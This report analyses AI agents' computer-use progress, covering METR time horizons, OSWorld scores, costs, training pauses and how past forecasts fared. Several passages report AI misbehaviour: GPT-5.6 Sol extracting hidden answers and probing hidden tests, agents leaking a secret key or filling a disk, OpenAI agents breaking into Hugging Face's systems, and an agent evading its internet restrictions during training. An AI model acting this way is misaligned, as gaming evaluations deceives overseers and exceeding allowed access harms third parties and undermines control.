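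Agents can also cost too much. In McKinsey's survey, about a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per OSWorld 2.0 task, including the failures. It completed 20.6% of tasks, so each finished task cost about $350. The figure for GPT-5.5 was about $196, because it finished fewer tasks but was much cheaper to run. Most people would charge less than $350 for 1.6 hours of filing expenses. Prices are falling, though, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost.

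An agent can also do damage while earning a good score. While completing OSWorld 2.0 tasks, one agent published a project that contained a secret access key. Another filled a computer's disk by downloading audio files, even though it had noticed the disk was nearly full. An employer would care a great deal about such damage, but a single completion rate wouldn't reveal it. Yuan and colleagues check for it separately on some of the tasks.

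The largest gap may be between tasks and jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI, an agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. People at work talk repeatedly with clients and colleagues to find out what they want, and have to keep their company's policies and plans in mind. The RLI excludes projects that require direct contact with a client. Brand and Burnham expect that agents with high scores on these tests would change jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. The companies that McKinsey's respondents say benefit most from AI have redesigned their work around it instead of adding it to existing routines, and that redesign takes longer than installing a new model.

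## How fast agents are improving, and what could change the rate

The length of the software tasks that the best models can finish has recently doubled about every four months. Screen-based computer use seems to be improving at a similar pace, but from a much lower level. Most of the evidence for both comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This evidence is clearer about how fast models are improving than about how much any one model can do.

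### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated reliability. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with 50% as the main standard. It pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

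odds of success = e^(β × log₂(*h*/*t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

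A one-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a one-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every task that takes an employee an hour. The people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who knows the project might need much less time. The tasks also come with precise instructions and a program that checks the result, and agents do worse on messier ones.

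The larger problem for predicting general computer use is that METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent can do nearly all of this by typing commands. A 12-hour horizon on such tasks is weak evidence of how long an agent can work in an accounting program through its graphical interface.

### The gap between software and screens

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to published scores from other tests. The best models' horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and they were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld, which tests desktop software, and WebArena, which tests websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around one or two minutes. They were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind those in the other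 fields.

Poor clicking explains some of this gap. OSWorld found misplaced clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the agent had planned its steps correctly. But agents on WebArena could read a text version of each page and were about as far behind, so clicking probably wasn't the only difficulty.

These estimates are rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, not per-task results, so it assumed the same β as for software. It took the human times from the length of recorded demonstrations. OSWorld was also the only test of its kind with usable data, and METR warns that benchmarks may be easier than real work in the same field.

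The same assumption gives a crude update. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified in June 2026. A typical task takes a person 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI. If every task were that long, the score would imply a 50% horizon of about 12 minutes. The same model completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which have a median length of 1.6 hours. That score implies a horizon of about 20 minutes. The two estimates are surprisingly close for such different tests.

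By comparison, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, at about 12 hours on its own tasks, which is 36 to 60 times as long. Computer use has improved a lot since 2025, but this comparison suggests that software has kept most of its lead.

Similar growth rates in two domains aren't evidence that skills transfer between them, because developers train their models directly for both. Some domains also improve more slowly. The horizon of Tesla's driving software, measured by how far it drives before a person has to intervene, took about 20 months to double.

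A time horizon may not make sense for some work, because longer tasks aren't reliably harder for agents. METR found that the length of a video barely affects how well models answer questions about it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The method therefore can't give a single horizon for all office work.

### How fast horizons double

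In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time depends on which years and which tasks one uses:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

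(METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the first row's estimate for the new tasks still uses their old results.)

Progress has clearly been faster since 2024 than over the whole period, but how much faster is less certain, because the new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by 20 days. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

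METR published another update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the update's main results, a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. Doubling every 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth per year, well below the 17-fold growth implied by the 89-day doubling time. Four months is therefore a reasonable round number for recent progress on software, and 89 days is probably too short to rely on.

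The doubling time is also less sensitive to errors in the data than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling times by as much as 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. This could happen if METR's more skilled professionals attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test with the published data.

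### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured how long people take on only five of them and the rest rely on estimates. Only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

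The problem was visible even below that limit. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts, and METR considered none of the figures reliable.

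The longer tasks in the November update should help, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates too. The claim that GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work means that it would succeed about half the time on well-specified programming projects that METR estimates would take a person about a week.

### Extending the trend

If a horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is:

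*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

The time it takes to reach a given horizon is the number of doublings needed multiplied by *D*. Going from one hour to a 40-hour week takes log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 doublings, which is 21 months if each doubling takes four months, or 37 months if each takes seven.

Agents have already made roughly this much progress on software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has one of about a week. The two models are about 19 months apart, slightly less than the 21 months that the formula gives with a four-month doubling time, though METR measured them on different sets of tasks.

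A domain that lags 50-fold needs another log₂(50) = 5.6 doublings to reach the same point. That takes 23 more months if each doubling takes four months, and 39 if each takes seven. The 23-month figure matches METR's 2025 estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

Suppose that in June 2026 the best agents could complete half of computer-use tasks that take 15 minutes, the middle of the rough range above. Reaching 40-hour tasks would take 7.3 doublings. That would happen in late 2028 with a four-month doubling time, in autumn 2030 with a seven-month one, and in 2038 with a 20-month one, the pace of Tesla's driving software.

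These dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. They depend on an estimate from two desktop tests being right and on the growth rate staying the same through a 160-fold increase. The effect of a small disagreement about *D* grows with every doubling, so the method is much more useful over one year than over four.

It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. METR (2026), an article on the method's limits by one of the original paper's main authors, notes that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while projects that take people months usually require collaboration. No task includes a manager or client to talk to. The measure therefore can't show whether an agent with a horizon of several months might replace a person who gets regular feedback or one who gets none.

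### Half the time, or four times in five

Most employers wouldn't give an agent work that it gets wrong half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts that model's horizon, as first measured, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is the length of task that an agent has an 80% chance of completing. With β at its usual 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings shorter. In the computer-use example, going from 50% to 80% reliability on 40-hour tasks would therefore take nine more months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

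Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. If its risk of making a mistake had stayed constant as it worked, the ratio would have been about a third, and its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. Something other than length must therefore make some tasks much harder for agents. METR saw this with GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks the agent always completed could delegate those quite safely, even if the agent's average success rate was modest.

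The 80% horizons also need some caution, because METR fits only two numbers for each model, the horizon and the slope, and doesn't measure the 80% horizon independently. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at anything. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, but stressed that both corrections were very uncertain.

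METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time, which would matter more for payroll or legal filings. Measuring it would require around 300 varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### OSWorld's scores since 2024

Among computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld has the longest record of scores. People complete about 72% of its tasks. These are notable agent scores from the past two years.

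| Date | Agent or model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Anthropic's first model with computer use | About 15%, as Amodei recalled |
| January 2025 | Operator | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | 47.5% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 74.0% (Verified) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% (Verified) |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% (Verified) |

Not all of the rise in scores reflects greater skill. The later scores come from the cleaned-up version of the test, and part of GPT-5.3-Codex's gain came from sharper screenshots.

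The odds of success rose from 0.62 for Operator to 5.1 for Opus 4.8. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6, that corresponds to 3.5 doublings of the horizon in 17 months, or one about every five months. This is close to the pace on software, as METR's 2025 comparison would suggest.

Each doubling of the horizon will now add less to the score. By the same calculation, the next three doublings would raise it from 83.5% to 90%, then 94%, then 97%. Scores would therefore level off even if agents kept improving at the same rate. They could also level off because the remaining tasks contain errors or because progress had slowed, and the cause couldn't be identified from the scores alone.

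Small differences between high scores on short tasks can also hide large differences on longer work, because errors compound. On the 50-step task described earlier, raising an agent's success rate at each step from 95% to 99% would raise its completion rate from about 8% to about 60%. The difference may be smaller in practice, because real agents can sometimes go back and correct a mistake. But short tests don't measure that ability very well, and they don't measure whether an agent remembers a constraint from an hour earlier.

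### Progress on real research tasks

Developers now publish some figures on the work their staff give to agents. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

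Fitting METR's curve to these four percentages, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives the following estimates:

| Reliability | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents' 50% time horizon grew nearly as fast on OpenAI's real tasks as on METR's, though from a much lower level, while their 80% horizon hardly grew. Success rates rose proportionately more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve, as METR warned could happen. The 80% figures are very sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far outside the two to eight hours it covers. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were one percentage point higher, the 80% horizon would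 be about 13 minutes, and if it were one point lower, about 20 minutes.

Ramez Naam makes a stronger case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the data on 80% success rates. He argues that influential forecasts and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what agents do in real work, and that the gap is widening. According to Faisal's summary, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while the extrapolated values are 33 to 41 times as long.

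The gap in level is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI acknowledged that week that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam's claim about the growth rate is less secure. OpenAI's figures at 50% show fairly rapid growth, and researchers tend to give an agent harder tasks once it can do the easy ones, which would hide some of its improvement.

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. So an agent may reach a long average horizon and still often fail at some ordinary parts of a job.

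Judgement seems to be one of the slower skills to improve. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time, but the results fit the argument that skills which are hard to grade will improve later than the rest.

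### The cost of building and grading environments

The trend will continue only if developers keep finding suitable practice tasks for their agents, and longer tasks cost more to make. METR's notes on the limits of its method describe building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive", and METR had to estimate the human time for 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

Someone should check that each training task is possible, though they don't need to measure exactly how long it takes a person. If an expert charges $100 an hour and does each task once, checking a thousand ten-minute tasks costs about $17,000, and checking a thousand 40-hour tasks costs $4 million. Large AI companies can afford that, but paying for a large set of long tasks in every program and profession would be much harder.

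Agents can take over some of this work, as one did for DeepSeek, but only where a program can recognise a good result.

Developers also have to keep fixing graders, which would otherwise reward agents in training for tricks like those GPT-5.6 Sol used in METR's test. Better agents find more of these tricks, so developers have more to fix.

### Longer attempts and more computation

Long tasks are expensive to build, and training agents on them is expensive too. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0. At that price, eight attempts at one task would cost about $576, and one pass through 10,000 such tasks, with eight attempts at each, would cost nearly $6 million. A developer pays less than the list price for its own model, but it may need several passes, and many of its experiments may fail.

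Training on long tasks is slow, even for developers who can afford to run many attempts at once. Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person. It needs eight hours for a task that takes a person 40, and the training algorithm can't score the attempt until it ends. At eight hours each, 100 consecutive rounds of training take 33 days. With tasks that take the agent ten minutes, they take 17 hours. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. They can also give partial credit, if they can find intermediate steps that are worth rewarding and hard to fake.

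Total computation could become a limit too. RL began as a small part of the cost of training a model, so developers could increase it very quickly. If RL rose from 2% to 50% of a fixed training budget, it would grow 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings. A developer can make that shift only once. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the total budget. If each doubling of training adds about the same amount of skill, as Amodei says, progress would then slow unless something else improved. Companies don't publish RL's share of their training budgets, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to this limit.

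Progress has shown little sign of slowing so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to researchers, but considered that estimate very uncertain.

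If this is right, better agents are helping to build their successors, and some of the obstacles above may matter less than they would have a year ago. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation. The public can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also cautions that the measure behind its estimate relies on easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work.

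### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also choose to slow down, as two did briefly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused its deployment-focused RL training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

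A broader pause followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A ban on tool use stops the kind of training that produced deep research, so these pauses affected agents more directly than a general limit on computation would have.

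Despite the September pause, by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. This suggests that OpenAI had resumed at least some of the paused work, but it doesn't prove that the pause was completely over, because much of the models' training could have happened before it.

A short pause has little effect on the trend. If horizons double every four months, losing two weeks leaves them about 8% lower than they would otherwise have been, and losing two months leaves them 29% lower. METR's measurements are too imprecise to detect the smaller gap and might miss the larger one. A single pause delays progress but doesn't change the doubling time afterwards. Developers would have to pause repeatedly to change it. If they stopped for two months in every twelve and made no progress in those months, a four-month doubling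 time would become 4.8 months.

Restrictions longer than the pauses of 2026 remain possible. In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* described a second essay by Amodei on pacing AI development, which sets out what Amodei thinks legislation should include and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Rules requiring safety checks before each large training run could slow progress more than those pauses did, because they would apply to every new model.

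## What forecasters predicted and how they have done

Several people have predicted what computer agents would be able to do by a given date. The forecasts that have come due were fairly close on test scores but far too low on AI companies' revenue. Forecasts of practical usefulness are harder to score because forecasters often didn't specify how to judge them.

### Two claims from February 2025

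In Sequoia Capital's interview about deep research, a host asked which kinds of application would break out in 2025. Tobin answered "clearly agents", and Fulford said she had been about to say the same. Tobin replied "I think so" when the host concluded that 2025 was "the year of the agent".

Nobody in the interview defined "year of the agent", and people who later judged the claim disagreed partly about what an agent is. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents when he came across Karpathy's view that agents "just don't work". Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern, but Willison prefers a different definition. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought calling 2025 the year of agents was defensible for coding but premature elsewhere, and suggested 2026 instead.

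OpenAI's own staff kept using ChatGPT as their default AI tool for work for the first few months after Codex came out, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Tobin seems to have been roughly right about programming but to have predicted everything else too early.

The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the bolder claim that the new agent could already handle "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks", though he called this a "very approximate vibe". Every's *Does OpenAI’s Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025) calculates that if the share were 5%, and each task stood for a job, it would cover 8.2 million American workers. Tobin thought Altman was referring to hours saved, and told Sequoia he didn't think any jobs were at risk.

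Altman's estimate can't be scored, because he didn't specify how well the agent had to do a task or how to count tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, ChatGPT agent produced acceptable work for 1.25% of freelance projects, which is a single-digit percentage. But that autumn OpenAI (2025) claimed that models at the level of GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about half of the tasks in GDPval. Neither test samples all valuable work, much of which is physical. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says AI could replace 40% of human tasks* (2025), Altman has since made a larger forecast of the same kind, saying he expects AI to do as many as 40% of current tasks by the end of the decade.

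### Forecasts of OSWorld scores

Forecasts of OSWorld scores are much easier to check. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey by the organisation AI Digest that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

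| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
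| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, which raised the starting scores for software repair and mathematics to about 72% and 24%.)

AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Even this optimistic group underestimated the OSWorld result by 12.6 points. On METR's curve, that gap is about one doubling of the time horizon, or four to five months of progress. But respondents were suitably uncertain, as the result fell within the ranges of about 86% of the 127 who gave a valid 80% range for OSWorld.

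Some of the more cautious respondents thought OSWorld would require skill with images, which language models lacked, but agents can do much of it through code. They may have judged correctly how slowly agents would learn to use a screen but overestimated how much the test required it.

The test's maintainers also revised most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since changed another 10% of the instructions. Epoch AI warns that correcting impossible or needlessly difficult tasks makes models appear to improve. An unknown part of the forecasters' 12.6-point error therefore comes from the revision. Traders on the prediction market Manifold argued over which version counted for a question about the same year-end score. Eli Lifland, who had helped run the survey, wanted to use the original version, but the official site had stopped reporting new scores for it. The question eventually resolved to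 a score of 70–80%.

A few forecasters did better later in the year. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, almost exactly right. Only 11 people had contributed forecasts, and they had already seen nearly half a year of results.

### How AI 2027 did in 2025

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In a footnote quoted in *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, the group forecast that agents in mid-2025 would "score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark of basic computer tasks". For comparison, the footnote gave scores of 38% for Operator and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert.

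The forecast score was reached a little late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% at the end of September. GPT-5 passed the forecast on 3 October, according to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), using an agent framework from the company Simular that made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. If the forecast was for August, the AI Futures Project expected the score four to five months after publication and it took six, so progress was 67–83% as fast as predicted. However, both scores are from OSWorld-Verified, and the forecast was for the original test.

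In the scenario, the leading company also reaches 80% internally by December 2025. The best public score at the end of that year was 72.6%, and outsiders can't check companies' internal scores.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast progress has been compared with the scenario as a whole. The graders calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Averaged within and across categories, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to "more like 75%".

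The overall percentage is best read as a rough summary. It covers only 15 predictions, 7 of them about computing power. Averaging all 15 equally would have given 75% from the start, but the graders didn't want computing power to count for so much. The grade for time horizons also depends on the baseline. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the scenario's published graph, which contained an error. The predicted speed-up of AI research from AI tools got a low grade, but the graders said in a reply published by Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting point.

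Dividing the time from publication to a predicted event by the pace of progress gives a revised date for that event. In the scenario, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, reaching the end of that process 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. The graders expected growth in computing power to slow, which would delay the end to about mid-2030 using their 65% figure.

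The AI Futures Project also graded its predictions about agents. It had predicted that companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet, but that these agents would "struggle to get widespread usage". It also expected specialised coding and research agents to begin transforming their professions. It judged both predictions broadly correct, citing ChatGPT agent's launch video, in which the agent booked a trip, and the rapid growth of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which was already bringing in over $500 million a year.

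These predictions were easier to make than they may seem. The scenario described research agents that "spend half an hour scouring the Internet", which deep research had already been doing for two months when the scenario was published. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* argues more generally that the descriptions that had come true were obvious, very general or already true at publication. Still, weak demand for general computer agents was a risky prediction for a scenario that otherwise expected very fast progress, and it was right.

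### When an agent could do Patel's taxes

In May 2025 Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, pressed two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, for dated predictions about computer use. Douglas had already volunteered one about software engineering. These are the main ones:

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents do close to a junior engineer's day of work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Met on METR's tasks, at 50% reliability |
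| An agent applies three effects in a row in Photoshop, selecting a particular photo | May 2026 | Probably met |
| Flight booking is "totally solved" | May 2026 | Close, but probably not met |
| An agent does Patel's taxes "with a high degree of trust" | May 2026 | Douglas predicted that it wouldn't |
| An agent reliably fills out receipts for company expense reports | End of 2026 | Not yet shown |
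| An agent reliably does the whole of Patel's taxes | End of 2026 | Douglas said yes, "if someone cares about it" |

Most of these results are judgements, because nobody agreed on a test. The coding forecast did well: METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. For the Photoshop forecast, the nearest evidence is Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% in June on OSWorld-Verified, which uses open-source programs rather than Photoshop. On a test of website tasks in March, GPT-5.4 scored 92.8%. A booking agent with that success rate would be useful, but few travellers would call the problem solved if it failed one time in fourteen.

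Expense reports look harder. In June, the best agents still failed about four in five tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which includes an expense claim. Anthropic has since reported much higher scores when partial credit is given, but an expense report with one wrong receipt still isn't reliable.

Patel later described the tax forecast as firmer than it was. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he wrote that Douglas and Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user could tell such an agent "Go do my taxes", and it would search the user's email and Amazon orders, chase people for invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. In the interview, Douglas had said this depended on someone doing "some amount of RL on correctly interpreting the tax code", for which he thought one person-month would be enough.

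That condition makes Douglas's answer a forecast of recipe reuse. Patel noticed this and asked whether a model at the end of 2026 would still be unable to do things it hadn't been explicitly trained for. Douglas replied that the model would make mistakes, but that people get their taxes wrong too. Earlier, when Patel raised the same point about May 2026, Bricken was more hopeful about transfer. He said "I think it could do that" and blamed the difficulty on access to accounts and the lack of a memory system. If an agent does file a good return, that will support Bricken's answer over Douglas's more cautious one only if the agent wasn't trained on taxes, and outsiders may never find out whether it was.

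Patel bet against the end-of-2026 date, partly because long tasks are slow to practise. He gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including tracking down receipts on different websites and emailing people for invoices. He compared computer use in 2025 to GPT-2 and this task to GPT-4. Language models took four years to make that step.

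### Forecasts still open

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they gave their answers some thought. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, in which respondents forecast, among other things, the year when AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours.

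| Forecaster | Forecast | Median or even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2028 |
| Experts | The same | 2030 |
| Public | The same | 2037 |
| Patel | A small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 |
| Patel | Learning any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does | 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
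| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same | Early 2030s |

The choice of tasks could matter more than which group is right. On METR's software tasks, GPT-6 Astra may already be fairly close to an 80% horizon of eight hours. A 50% horizon of a working week implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours if METR's usual ratio between the two holds, or a little under four hours with the ratio for Opus 4.5. On the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give their agents, however, the 80% horizon was only about 16 minutes in October. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, which would happen in mid-2028 if each took four months and in mid-2034 if each took 19 months. The 19-month rate is estimated from OpenAI's own 80% figures and is much less certain.

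The experts may be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower. Still, the Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier.

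The dates Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in February 2026 shouldn't be applied to office work. In the interview with Patel, Douglas said coding came first because code is easy to grade, good coding agents are immensely valuable to the companies that build them, and researchers respect a model that beats them at a mathematics contest more than one that makes a better Excel model. He also thought computer use wasn't fundamentally different and needed only enough effort. If he is right, office work could follow coding quite quickly, especially if automated coders help build the training environments. But most of the work Patel wants from a tax agent is finding out what happened and asking the right people, and faster coding wouldn't necessarily give agents more practice at that.

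A few open forecasts are more directly about practical work. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is a market on the highest official automation rate on freelance projects by 31 December 2026. In February, traders put the median at about 30%, with roughly a 30% chance that the final score would be 21.25% or lower. The best score in October was 21.25%. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. That would be evidence of learning on the job, which Patel doesn't expect agents to do as well as a person until 2032.

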